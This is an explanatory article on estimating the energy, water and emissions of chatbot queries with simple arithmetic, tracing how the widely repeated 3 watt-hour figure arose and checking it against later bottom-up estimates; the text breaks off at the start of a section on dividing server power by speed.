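# Checking claims about the environmental cost of chatbot queries with simple arithmetic

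## What does a chatbot query use, and how can an outsider estimate it?

The environmental cost of a chatbot query is the electricity and water used to answer one message to a system such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, plus the carbon dioxide emitted in generating that electricity. A query means the message and its reply, which many researchers call a "prompt". Companies publish very little of this information. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use into a database and found that only Google, OpenAI and the French firm Mistral had released their own per-query figures. Mistral's covered emissions and water but not energy. Outsiders therefore have to estimate these figures themselves, usually with a few multiplications and divisions.

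Most people encounter the subject through slogans, such as the popular claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) reports a figure of 519 millilitres for 100 words. The claim gives an absolute quantity but doesn't specify whether the water is used to cool the data centre, generate its electricity, or both.

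People also repeat that a ChatGPT query takes ten times the energy of a web search, a comparison that Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* credits to the International Energy Agency. An error in the energy figure for either the query or the search would make this ratio wrong. The usual figure for the query is around 3 watt-hours, according to the research group Epoch AI.

The headline of ABC News' *AI is an energy and water hog* (2026) gives no figure to support the label. In the story, Seth Borenstein of the Associated Press writes that the world's data centres used 448 trillion watt-hours of electricity in the previous year, and also passes on experts' advice that individuals should use chatbots less. Claims about an industry and claims about one person's habits need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

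Other slogans make the environmental cost sound small. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as one almond. Experts told Becker (2026), in *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?*, that there is too little public data on data-centre water use to verify his figure.

### The path of one query

When someone in Belgium asks a chatbot for a recipe, the message travels over the internet to a data centre, a building full of servers. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) points out that this data centre may well be in the United States. Software there splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model takes in and puts out. For OpenAI's models, a token averages three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word reply is about 400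 tokens.

Specialised chips in the servers, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's own equivalent, do the heavy computation. They first process the question's tokens together, in a phase called prefill, and then generate the reply one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Because each new token needs its own pass through the model, a generated token takes roughly three to five times the energy of an input token, according to *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026).

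Running a finished model to answer a query is called inference. Training, which builds the model, uses resources once, while inference uses more with every query. Most per-query figures cover only inference.

Operators usually run many users' queries through the same chips at once. This is called batching, and it spreads the chips' electricity use over many replies. The energy per reply also depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum computing speed that the operator achieves in practice. When utilisation is low, more chips have to run to produce the same number of replies, so each reply uses more energy.

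Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how data centres remove that heat. Air or liquid first carries it away from the chips without evaporating any water. Any evaporation happens at the next stage, when the heat leaves the building. Many data centres have cooling towers, which evaporate some of the water and recirculate the rest, usually for three to ten cycles, until minerals build up and the operator has to discharge it and add fresh water. Others draw in outside air and need water only when the weather is too hot or too dry. Dry coolers need no water, but they generally use more electricity.

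Power plants also use water, which researchers call off-site water to distinguish it from the on-site water that cools the data centre. Plants that burn coal or gas also emit carbon dioxide. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) put the 2024 average for the grids that supply Google's data centres at 345 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, or 94 grams after crediting Google for the clean power it buys. Multiplying a query's energy use by a figure like these gives its emissions from electricity.

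### Watts and watt-hours

A watt measures power, the rate at which a device uses electricity. A watt-hour (Wh) measures energy, which is power multiplied by time. A 10-watt bulb lit for two minutes uses 10 × 2/60, or about 0.33 Wh. In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, Joshi quotes Altman's June 2025 statement that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, about what an efficient bulb uses in a couple of minutes.

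A thousand watt-hours make a kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on a household electricity bill. Engineers often prefer joules, and one watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

The distinction matters because a device that draws many watts uses little energy if it runs only briefly. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a power rating of 700 watts, seventy times that of the bulb, yet it uses only 0.19 Wh in one second at full power. News reports usually describe data centres in megawatts, because grid operators have to know how much power they draw at any moment, and queries in watt-hours. To compare the two, a reader needs to know a length of time and the number of queries handled in it.

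### Two formulas

A serial calculation is an estimate made through a chain of multiplications and divisions. Scientists also call it a back-of-envelope or Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. A standard example is estimating how many piano tuners work in Chicago. The mathematics magazine Plus estimates that the city needs 33,750 tunings a year and that one tuner can do 1,000, which gives about 34 tuners. The true number is unlikely to be exactly 34, but it probably lies between 10 and 100.

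For a chatbot the calculation runs: energy per query equals tokens, times energy per token, times overhead. In symbols:

$$E_{\text{query}} = (N_{\text{in}} \, e_{\text{in}} + N_{\text{out}} \, e_{\text{out}}) \times \text{PUE}$$

Here $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens, and $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$ are the energy the servers use per token of each kind. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling, power conversion and other overhead add 20 per cent to the computers' electricity use. *LLM Inference Should Be Evaluated as Energy-to-Token Production* (2026) gives a worldwide average of 1.56 and says the best operators reach 1.08 or 1.09. Some estimates include another multiplier for electricity not counted in the active servers'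 use or the PUE. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses 1.31.

The energy per token is the hard part for an outsider to estimate, and the usual approach is to divide power by speed. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial AI services, starts with the chip's rated power, takes 70 per cent of it where the vendor gives no better figure, multiplies by PUE and divides by the tokens produced per second.

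To take invented round numbers, suppose a chip and its share of the server draw 900 watts, and the chip produces 500 tokens a second for all its users together. Each token then takes 900/500 = 1.8 joules, or 0.0005 Wh, so a 400-token reply takes 0.2 Wh. A 40-token question, at a quarter of the energy per token, adds only 0.005 Wh. With a PUE of 1.2, the query takes about 0.25 Wh.

Water per query equals energy times litres per kilowatt-hour. The fuller form separates on-site from off-site water:

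$$W_{\text{query}} = E_{\text{servers}} \times (\text{WUE} + \text{PUE} \times w_{\text{grid}})$$

$E_{\text{servers}}$ is the query's energy before multiplying by PUE. WUE, water usage effectiveness, is the number of litres of water a data centre uses on site for each kilowatt-hour its computers use, and $w_{\text{grid}}$ is the number of litres that power plants use to generate a kilowatt-hour. PUE multiplies only the grid term because the plants also supply the building's overhead, while WUE is measured against the computers' electricity alone. Li and colleagues use this formula.

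To estimate water use in the same example, we can use Google's WUE of 1.15 litres per kWh and the US average of 3.1 litres per kWh for power plants. A litre per kWh equals a millilitre per Wh, so no conversion is needed. With these inputs, the 0.205 Wh at the servers uses 0.24 millilitres on site and the 0.25 Wh from the grid uses about 0.76 millilitres at the power plants, for a total of about one millilitre.

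Any figure in litres also depends on whether it counts withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a facility takes in, including what it later returns. Consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports both for a French supercomputing centre, which took in 3 million litres in a year and evaporated half of them. Dividing the evaporated 1.5 million litres by the year's 21.9 million kWh gives a WUE of 0.07 litres per kWh. Using withdrawal instead would double it. The gap is much wider at American power plants, which withdraw 43.8 litres per kWh and consume 3.1.

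### What to count, and from which end

Every estimate has a measurement boundary, the list of what it counts and what it omits. Bahi records five items for each entry in the database: the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, the building's overhead, and the manufacture of the hardware. Estimates usually omit training, the internet connection and the user's phone or laptop.

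The choice of what to count can change the estimate a good deal. Elsworth and colleagues, who work at Google, measured 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini text prompt when they counted the whole server, idle machines and overhead. They got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the active chips in the most efficient data centres. Google's water figure of 0.26 millilitres, or five drops, covers on-site cooling. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports researchers' objection that the real figure is far higher when the power plants are included.

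Google's researchers made a top-down estimate by dividing the energy used by all the machines serving Gemini by the number of prompts. If a fleet uses 300,000 kWh in a day and answers a billion queries, each query accounts for 0.3 Wh on average. This method includes the real system's inefficiencies, but it needs records that only the operator has. A bottom-up estimate adds up the computation that one query needs and converts it to energy, as in the 900-watt example. Outsiders can do this with public specifications and some guesses about the model, but the accuracy of the result depends on those guesses.

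Dividing total electricity use by the number of queries gives a mean, which a few very heavy queries can pull far above the typical case. If nine queries use 0.2 Wh each and the tenth uses 20 Wh, the mean is about 2.2 Wh, while the median, or middle value, is still 0.2 Wh. The median better describes an ordinary query, but estimating the load on the grid requires the mean, because it includes the electricity used by the heavy queries.

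### How wrong can an estimate be and still be useful?

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a quantity a thousand times another is three orders of magnitude larger. Two quantities have the same order of magnitude if they are within roughly a factor of ten of each other. The university physics textbook *Units and Measurement* (UCF Pressbooks) recommends using no more than one significant figure in an estimate, because the order of magnitude is usually all you need.

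When you multiply several inputs to get an estimate, their errors multiply too. If three inputs are each uncertain by a factor of two and all err in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of eight. But if the errors are independent, some will tend to offset others, and the typical combined error is about $2^{\sqrt{3}}$, or 3.3, which is where a phrase like "good to a factor of three" comes from.

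An estimate this rough can still rule out some claims. Suppose it gives 0.2 Wh, so that the truth probably lies between 0.07 and 0.6 Wh. A claim of 200 Wh is a thousand times the estimate and more than three hundred times the top of the range. For it to be true, ten separate inputs would each have to be wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, and the calculation does not have ten inputs. A claim of 0.4 Wh may well be right, but the calculation cannot settle it. A claim of 2 Wh is about three times the top of the range, so judging it means examining the inputs one by one and deciding how far to trust them.

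Cancellation between input errors does not correct a mistake in the structure of the calculation. An analyst who confuses water withdrawal with water consumption at American power plants will be off by a factor of 14, however carefully they chose the other inputs. Comparing estimates that describe different systems can cause similar errors. Bahi found that 33 published estimates for a short chat answer ranged from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a hundredfold spread, even after adjustment to a common boundary. The five that described the default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or a generic large commercial system, agreed within a factor of 1.8.

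## Where did the figure of 3 watt-hours, or ten web searches, come from?

The figure comes from *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a four-page commentary in the energy journal Joule. Alex de Vries, then a PhD candidate at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, calculated about 3 Wh per request in two ways. He divided the estimated electricity use of ChatGPT's servers by the number of requests, and he multiplied Google's energy figure for a web search by ten. He had to rely on an estimate for the servers because OpenAI had not published a measurement of ChatGPT's electricity use.

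Later accounts often mention only one of these calculations. Epoch AI traces the figure to the server estimate, while *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the comparison with search.

### The server estimate

De Vries took the number of servers from SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry. In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), published that February, two of its analysts estimated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers to run ChatGPT. Each held eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which makes 28,936 chips. Patel and Ahmad were estimating what ChatGPT cost to run, so de Vries had to supply the power figure himself. He used 6.5 kilowatts, the draw of an A100 server at full capacity, and assumed that the servers ran at that level all day:

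$$\frac{3{,}617 \times 6.5\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h}}{195\ \text{million requests}} = \frac{564\ \text{MWh}}{195\ \text{million requests}} \approx 2.9\ \text{Wh per request}$$

The arithmetic is correct, and de Vries described the result as "at most" 2.9 Wh.

The number of servers behind the 2.9 Wh figure was calculated, not counted, so the figure isn't really a top-down estimate. Patel and Ahmad estimated the computation needed for one reply and multiplied it by 195 million replies a day (13 million users with 15 replies each) to get the server count. De Vries then divided the servers' daily energy use by the same 195 million, so the number of requests cancels out. With half as much traffic, the model would have given half as many servers and the same 2.9 Wh per request.

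Spreading 28,936 chips over 195 million daily requests gives each request 12.8 seconds of one A100's time. Each chip draws about 810 watts, including its share of the server, so it uses 2.9 Wh in 12.8 seconds. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as Patel and Ahmad's reasons for thinking a reply takes that long.

### How good were the inputs?

The weakest assumption is the length of the reply. Patel and Ahmad used an average reply of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, and a sequence length of 4,000 tokens, which Epoch AI reads as the length of the input. Epoch AI considers the assumed reply length the most important reason the result is too high.

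Four days after the first article, the same SemiAnalysis analysts published better evidence on reply length. *Peeling The Onion's Layers* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) examined 84 real replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and found an average of about 350 tokens, including text that users never saw. If energy were proportional to reply length, replacing 2,000 tokens with 350 would cut 2.9 Wh to about 0.5 Wh. This correction is rough because Bing was answering searches, ChatGPT's users may have wanted longer answers, and a model uses energy to read the input however short the reply is. De Vries's commentary, published eight months later, still used the original server count.

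Assuming full power around the clock also raises the estimate. Patel and Ahmad had allowed for the hardware standing idle half the time, but de Vries counted those idle hours at full power. If the servers averaged 70 per cent of peak power, as Epoch AI assumes, the figure falls to 2.0 Wh.

De Vries also left out cooling, which would raise the estimate. He told Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* that he had no data on it, but thought it would add around 10 per cent at Google and 50 per cent in an average data centre. Applying both corrections gives 2.2 Wh at a site as efficient as Google's and 3.0 Wh at an average one, so "at most" applied only to the servers' electricity, not the whole building's.

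The A100 was a sensible choice of chip for early 2023, but Nvidia was already selling its more efficient successor, the H100, when de Vries wrote. Patel and Ahmad also assumed a model that used all of its 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. In February 2025, Epoch AI redid the calculation with shorter replies, H100 chips and a model that uses fewer parameters per token, and got about 0.3 Wh.

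For early 2023, the true figure may have been closer to 2.9 Wh than the reply length alone suggests. Sam Altman had said that ChatGPT cost "a couple or more cents" per conversation, as quoted in Reuters' *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023). Patel and Ahmad's model gives 0.36 cents per reply, or 2.2 cents for a conversation of six replies, which roughly agrees with Altman's remark. If real replies were much shorter than Patel and Ahmad assumed, the servers may also have been less efficient than they assumed, and the two errors would partly offset each other.

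De Vries also pointed to a similar measured figure. BLOOM, an open research model, used 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. But Epoch AI notes that BLOOM was handling relatively few requests and did not batch them, so its figure is a poor guide to the energy use of a busy commercial service.

### Ten times a search

In February 2023 John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. VOA also ran the story as *Google Grits Over AI Costs* (2023). De Vries multiplied 0.3 Wh, Google's published figure for a search, by Hennessy's factor of ten to get 3 Wh.

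Hennessy was talking about money. The story was about how chatbots might affect Alphabet's profits, and he expected the expense to fall, calling it "a couple year problem at worst". Electricity is a small part of the cost of a search. Morgan Stanley put the cost of a Google search at about a fifth of a cent, and at 10 cents per kWh, 0.3 Wh of electricity costs 0.003 cents, or 1.5 per cent of that. A chatbot query could cost ten times as much as a search because it needs expensive chips, so its cost is a poor guide to how much electricity it uses.

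Even the cost ratio was uncertain. Patel and Ahmad's estimate of 0.36 cents per reply is less than twice Morgan Stanley's estimate for a search, although the two may not include the same expenses. Luccioni and colleagues add that Hennessy had no connection to OpenAI or to Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, so his knowledge of ChatGPT's costs was second-hand.

The 0.3 Wh figure is older still. It comes from *Powering a Google search*, a blog post by Google (2009) responding to exaggerated press reports that a search used half as much energy as boiling a kettle and emitted 7 grams of carbon dioxide. Google replied that the average search used 0.0003 kWh, including the work of building the search index, and emitted 0.2 grams. The Sunday Times later accepted the emissions figure.

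This number was 14 years old when de Vries used it. Luccioni and colleagues point out that search engines in 2009 matched text with much simpler methods, whereas today's use the same family of neural networks as chatbots. This change would raise the energy per search, while more efficient servers would lower it, and we can't tell from the 2009 post which effect is larger.

De Vries noted that his two results were in line with each other. Although they share no data, each could easily be wrong by a factor of several, so their agreement to within 4 per cent could be luck. The agreement also doesn't confirm the ratio of ten, which is an input to the calculation from Hennessy's remark and appears in the server calculation only when someone divides 2.9 Wh by Google's 2009 figure. If a search now takes 0.1 Wh, a 2.9 Wh query would use as much energy as 29 searches, and if it takes 1 Wh, about three.

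### As much electricity as Ireland

De Vries's commentary is also the source of the claim that AI could make Google use as much electricity as Ireland. Patel and Ahmad had calculated that running ChatGPT for every Google search would take 512,821 servers. De Vries calculated that, at 6.5 kW each, these servers would use 80 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day, or 29.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, compared with Ireland's 29.3 TWh. He divided the daily total by Google's 9 billion searches a day and got 8.9 Wh per search. From a similar estimate by New Street Research, of 400,000 servers, he got 22.8 TWh a year and 6.9 Wh per search.

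The 8.9 Wh figure wrongly divides Patel and Ahmad's energy total by de Vries's number of searches. Patel and Ahmad had assumed 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day, which is three times de Vries's number. Dividing by their own number gives 2.9 Wh again, because they got the total by scaling up their ChatGPT estimate.

| Calculation | Searches a day | Wh per search | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
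| Patel and Ahmad's servers and searches | 27.6 billion | 2.9 | 29.2 |
| De Vries's published version | 9 billion | 8.9 | 29.2 |
| De Vries's searches at ChatGPT's 2.9 Wh | 9 billion | 2.9 | 9.5 |

Morgan Stanley's count of 3.3 trillion searches a year is about 9 billion a day, which supports de Vries's number. If that number is right, the total should have been 9.5 TWh, about a third of Ireland's consumption. If Patel and Ahmad were right about the number of searches, the 29.2 TWh total still holds, but 8.9 Wh per search is too high. De Vries gives no search count for New Street's estimate, so it isn't clear whether the 6.9 Wh figure is wrong for the same reason.

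He called this a worst case and thought it unlikely to happen quickly, because it required every search to become a chatbot exchange on 2023 hardware and software. "It's not going to happen like that," he told Scientific American. Nvidia could not have supplied the servers, which would have cost Google about $100 billion, or $33 billion a year over three years. He put Google Search's annual operating profit at around $42 billion.

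Patel and Ahmad had also written that the scenario was "never going to happen". In their follow-up article, they assumed 350-token replies, no AI in a fifth of searches, and Google's own chips. These assumptions reduced the added cost from $36 billion a year to $3 billion.

De Vries thought Nvidia's sales were a more realistic guide to AI's electricity use. The 100,000 AI servers he expected the company to deliver in 2023 would use at most 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year, which he called almost negligible next to the 205 TWh used by all data centres. If Nvidia were shipping 1.5 million a year by 2027, those would use 85 to 134 TWh. This industry-wide forecast doesn't depend on the figure of 2.9 Wh per query, so showing that that figure is too high does not refute it.

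More recent estimates of the energy an all-AI search engine would use are much lower. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh.

### How the figure spread

In May 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit that does research for electricity companies, included the comparison in the key messages of *Powering Intelligence* (2024). The report gave 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request and 0.3 Wh for a Google search, citing de Vries but leaving out his "at most". EPRI also repeated the 29.2 TWh scenario without the conditions that he and SemiAnalysis had attached, and by then the server count was 15 months old.

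Journalists then cited EPRI. Axios' *AI data center demand poised to juice U.S. power needs* (2024) called the comparison a "stunning stat", and The Star's *Power grab* (2024) credited it to both EPRI and Goldman Sachs. Gizmodo Australia attributed the same two numbers to the IEA, as did AFP's *Generative AI's environmental impact in figures* (2025), which stated without qualification that every ChatGPT request consumes 2.9 Wh. EPRI's number came from de Vries, and the other institutions gave the same pair of figures, so they were probably repeating him too, although to a reader they appear to agree independently.

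Some repetitions added new errors. Trindade Pereira (2025) reported for Euronews that 9 billion daily chatbot searches would add nearly 10 TWh of electricity demand a year. That figure is 9 billion times 2.9 Wh over 365 days, without subtracting the energy used by the searches people already make. Subtracting it gives about 8.5 TWh. EPRI, which Trindade Pereira cites for the 2.9 Wh, had given 29.2 TWh for the same scenario, and neither publication mentions the threefold difference.

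Luccioni and colleagues measured how common the figure had become in 100 news articles that Google News returned for "ChatGPT energy consumption". All were published by 11 April 2025, two months after Epoch AI's revision. Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, 22 gave a different precise number, and only five called for caution or more transparency.

The figure was still in use in August 2026, when Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026), a note on the energy the environmental group uses for its own AI studies, cited de Vries's commentary as a sign that the group's estimates might be ten times too low. But EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), which accompanied an update of its report, gives no energy figure per query.

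De Vries's 2.9 Wh was a reasonable upper estimate for early 2023. He used the only public server count, said which way his result was likely to be wrong, and asked regulators to consider making AI developers disclose their energy use. But he ignored SemiAnalysis's own evidence on reply length and used mismatched search counts. Most of the later problems came from people who presented his upper estimate for 2023 as the typical value for 2024 and 2025.

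When Google published its figure of 0.24 Wh for Gemini in 2025, de Vries, who now publishes as de Vries-Gao, objected that Google was comparing a median with earlier estimates based on averages. The objection is fair, but his own figure of 2.9 Wh was an average over replies that Patel and Ahmad had assumed to be 2,000 tokens long, and that assumption also contributes to the gap between his figure and Google's.

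## How do you estimate a query's electricity from the chip upwards, and which assumptions matter most?

In February 2025, Epoch AI estimated the electricity used by a 500-token reply from GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main general-purpose model. It counted the arithmetic needed to produce the reply, converted that into seconds of chip time, and multiplied by the power the chip draws.

$$\text{operations} = 500 \times 2 \times 100\ \text{billion} = 10^{14}$$

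$$\text{chip time} = \frac{10^{14}}{9.89 \times 10^{14}\ \text{per second} \times 10\%} \approx 1\ \text{second}$$

$$\text{energy} = 1\ \text{s} \times 1{,}500\ \text{W} \times 70\% = 1{,}050\ \text{J} \approx 0.3\ \text{Wh}$$

For each token, a model does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 200 billion operations per token. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed it would finish a 500-token reply in about a tenth of a second. At 10 per cent utilisation it would need about one second. The user waits much longer because the chip processes many people's replies at once, and the one second is this reply's share of its time.

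### Tokens, parameters and power

Epoch AI deliberately set its token count too high, at 500 per reply, roughly double the average of about 260 in a large collection of chatbot conversations. Replies seem to have grown since. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of openly available models at the University of Michigan and found that chat replies averaged 717 tokens, so 500 no longer looks too high. The token count is the easiest input for a reader to replace. A 150-word reply is about 200 tokens, which brings the estimate down to 0.12 Wh.

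The number of parameters in GPT-4o is a guess, because OpenAI has not published it. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 200 billion, give or take a factor of two, and thought GPT-4o was probably a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Among such models with published sizes, Mixtral uses about one parameter in 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3 one in 18 (37 billion out of 671 billion). To be cautious, Epoch AI took the top of its range, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter were active. If GPT-4o had DeepSeek-V3's ratio instead, 22 billion of the 400 billion would be active and the estimate would be 0.07 Wh per query.

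Energy per token falls more slowly than the number of active parameters. Chung and colleagues compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family that have about 30 billion parameters each. One uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, and the other uses about 3 billion. The formula predicts a tenfold difference in energy per token, but they measured a factor of 3.6. A much larger Qwen model with only 22 billion active parameters used more energy per token than the 32-billion-parameter model because it needed more chips to fit in memory.

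Power is the input known most precisely. A server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and cooling and other building overhead add 10 to 20 per cent, which gives about 1,500 watts. Microsoft researchers measured chips running language models at 60 to 80 per cent of their rated power, so the estimate takes 70 per cent of 1,500 watts, or 1,050 watts. Since the hardware cannot draw more than its maximum for long, this figure could be too low by a factor of 1.4 at most.

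### Inferring utilisation from prices

The 10 per cent utilisation is the least obvious input. Epoch AI inferred it from the prices companies charge for access to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that anyone can download. Because many companies sell access to this same model, Epoch AI assumed that competition leaves them no profit and that the price equals the cost of renting the chips.

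Each Llama token takes 2 × 405 billion = 810 billion operations, so a million tokens take 8.1 × 10¹⁷. An H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can do up to 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations in that hour if it stores numbers with 8 bits, as most of these companies do. At full speed, a million tokens would therefore cost about 22 cents, but the average price was $3.50. If the whole difference comes from chips working below their peak, they run at well under a fifth of peak speed. Epoch AI settled on a tenth.

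The ratio of $3.50 to 22 cents is about 16, which implies 6 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10 per cent but applied it to the chip's speed with 16-bit numbers, which is half the speed behind the 6 per cent figure, so the two shortcuts nearly cancel. Taken literally, the price implies 129 trillion useful operations a second instead of the estimate's 99 trillion, which would lower the result from 0.3 to 0.23 Wh.

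The assumption of zero profit matters more. If half the price went to profit and other expenses, each reply would take half as much chip time and energy as estimated. If the company sold below cost, the estimate would be too low.

### Why the chips are slow, and what batching does

A chip reaches only a small part of its top speed because it spends most of its time waiting for data. It has to reread the model's parameters from memory for every new token, and the memory can't supply them as fast as the processors could use them. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the processors of an A100 running a small Llama model were executing instructions only about a quarter of the time.

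Batching reduces the energy per token because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone in the batch. In tests by Chung and colleagues, larger batches cut this energy by a factor of three to five. Memory limits the batch size, because each conversation needs its own space and long ones need more. One Qwen model could handle 512 ordinary chats at once but only 128 long problem-solving sessions. Larger batches also slow down each user's reply.

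Batching also helps less when inputs are long. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared batches of 16 requests with single requests, all with ten-token replies. Batching cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when the input was 512 tokens long, but by a factor of only 1.2 when it was about 4,000.

The speed an operator promises its users can matter even more than these limits. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second, and 1,376 in the fastest configuration tested. Both per-chip figures include input tokens. DeepSeek-R1 has the same 37 billion active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, so the two speeds correspond to utilisation of about 0.5 and 10 per cent.

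The chip's generation also changes the result. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports that the newer B300 produces 1,779 tokens a second per chip, 24 times as many as the H100 with the same model and the same speed per user. The B300 draws more power than the H100, but far less than 24 times as much, so an estimate based on H100s will be too high for a service that has moved to newer chips, if the model and the replies stay the same.

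### Changing one input at a time

Doubling the tokens, the parameters or the power doubles the result, and doubling the utilisation halves it.

| Change to Epoch AI's inputs | Wh per query |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Reply of 260 tokens | 0.15 |
| Reply of 2,000 tokens | 1.2 |
| 37 billion active parameters | 0.11 |
| 175 billion active parameters | 0.5 |
| 2,000 tokens and 175 billion parameters | 2.1 |
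| Utilisation of 20% | 0.15 |
| Utilisation of 5% | 0.6 |
| Servers at full power | 0.4 |

The older figure of 3 Wh was based on 2,000 tokens and 175 billion parameters. Using both values multiplies the result by seven and recovers most of that figure. Running the servers at full power, as de Vries assumed, would bring it to almost exactly 3 Wh. The close match is partly luck, since he was describing an older chip and left out cooling.

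### Long inputs

So far the calculation has ignored the user's message, which is reasonable for a typed question. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the input from 16 to 2,048 tokens and kept the reply at 256, the energy stayed within 2 per cent of 440 joules. A long uploaded document, however, can raise the energy use substantially. Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 input tokens, the length of a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000, about 200 pages.

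Energy use rises faster than input length because the model relates every input token to every other one, so part of the work grows with the square of the length. If all the work were proportional to length, a tenfold longer input would add about ten times as much energy, and the total would be around 22 Wh instead of 40.

Epoch AI also explains why its own figure may be too high. If energy use grew with the square of input length, a million-token input would take about a hundred times as much energy as a 100,000-token one, or roughly 4 kWh, yet Google already accepted inputs of one to two million tokens. Epoch AI concluded that Google had almost certainly found a more efficient method, but did not know whether OpenAI had one.

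Benchmark speeds for Llama 3.1 405B also suggest that a query's energy use grows more slowly than the square of its length. On the same eight-chip server, the model generated 579 tokens a second with 5,000-token inputs and 500-token replies, and 370 with 20,000-token inputs and 2,000-token replies. At constant power, the longer query uses 6.3 times the energy. Its input and reply are each four times as long, so energy would rise by a factor of 4 if it were proportional to length and 16 if it grew with the square.

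When a user asks several questions about one document, the operator can save energy by keeping the processed input in memory, but the chip still has to read it for every new token. In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect for inputs of the length typical of AI agents, whose median they put at 68,000 tokens. Reusing the stored input removed 93 per cent of the energy needed to process it, and reading it back made up 86 per cent of the energy that remained.

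### How the errors combine

Suppose the token count, the active parameters, the utilisation and the power are each uncertain by a factor of two. If all four errors push the result in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 2⁴ = 16. If the errors are independent, the typical combined error is a factor of $2^{\sqrt{4}} = 4$.

For a central estimate of 0.3 Wh, typical errors give a range of about 0.07 to 1.2 Wh, and worst-case errors give 0.02 to 4.7 Wh. Epoch AI tried various assumptions and got results from 0.1 to 4 Wh. The old 3 Wh figure is outside the typical range but inside the worst-case one, so it is unlikely but possible. To reach 3 Wh, the tokens, parameters and utilisation would all have to be off by a factor of two in the direction that raises the estimate, and the servers would have to run at about 90 per cent of maximum power.

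The estimate is also more likely to be too high than too low, because Epoch AI deliberately chose high values for two of its inputs. With the average reply it cites (260 tokens) and its best guess for the model (200 billion parameters, a quarter of them active), the same calculation gives only 0.08 Wh.

A factor of two is too narrow a range for utilisation, however, unless we know that the operator batches well. SemiAnalysis's DeepSeek speeds differ by a factor of 18 on one type of chip. At 1 per cent utilisation, the GPT-4o reply would take 3 Wh, even with Epoch AI's other inputs unchanged. The expense is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would accept such low utilisation. At 10 per cent, the billion ChatGPT messages a day that Epoch AI reports would occupy about 12,000 H100s, which would rent for some $560,000 a day. At 1 per cent, both the number of chips and the rent would be ten times as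 high.

### Dividing power by speed

A second bottom-up method divides a server's power by its speed, which avoids guessing the number of operations and the utilisation. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025, later published in Joule) starts from the tokens per second that a whole server produces in published benchmarks.

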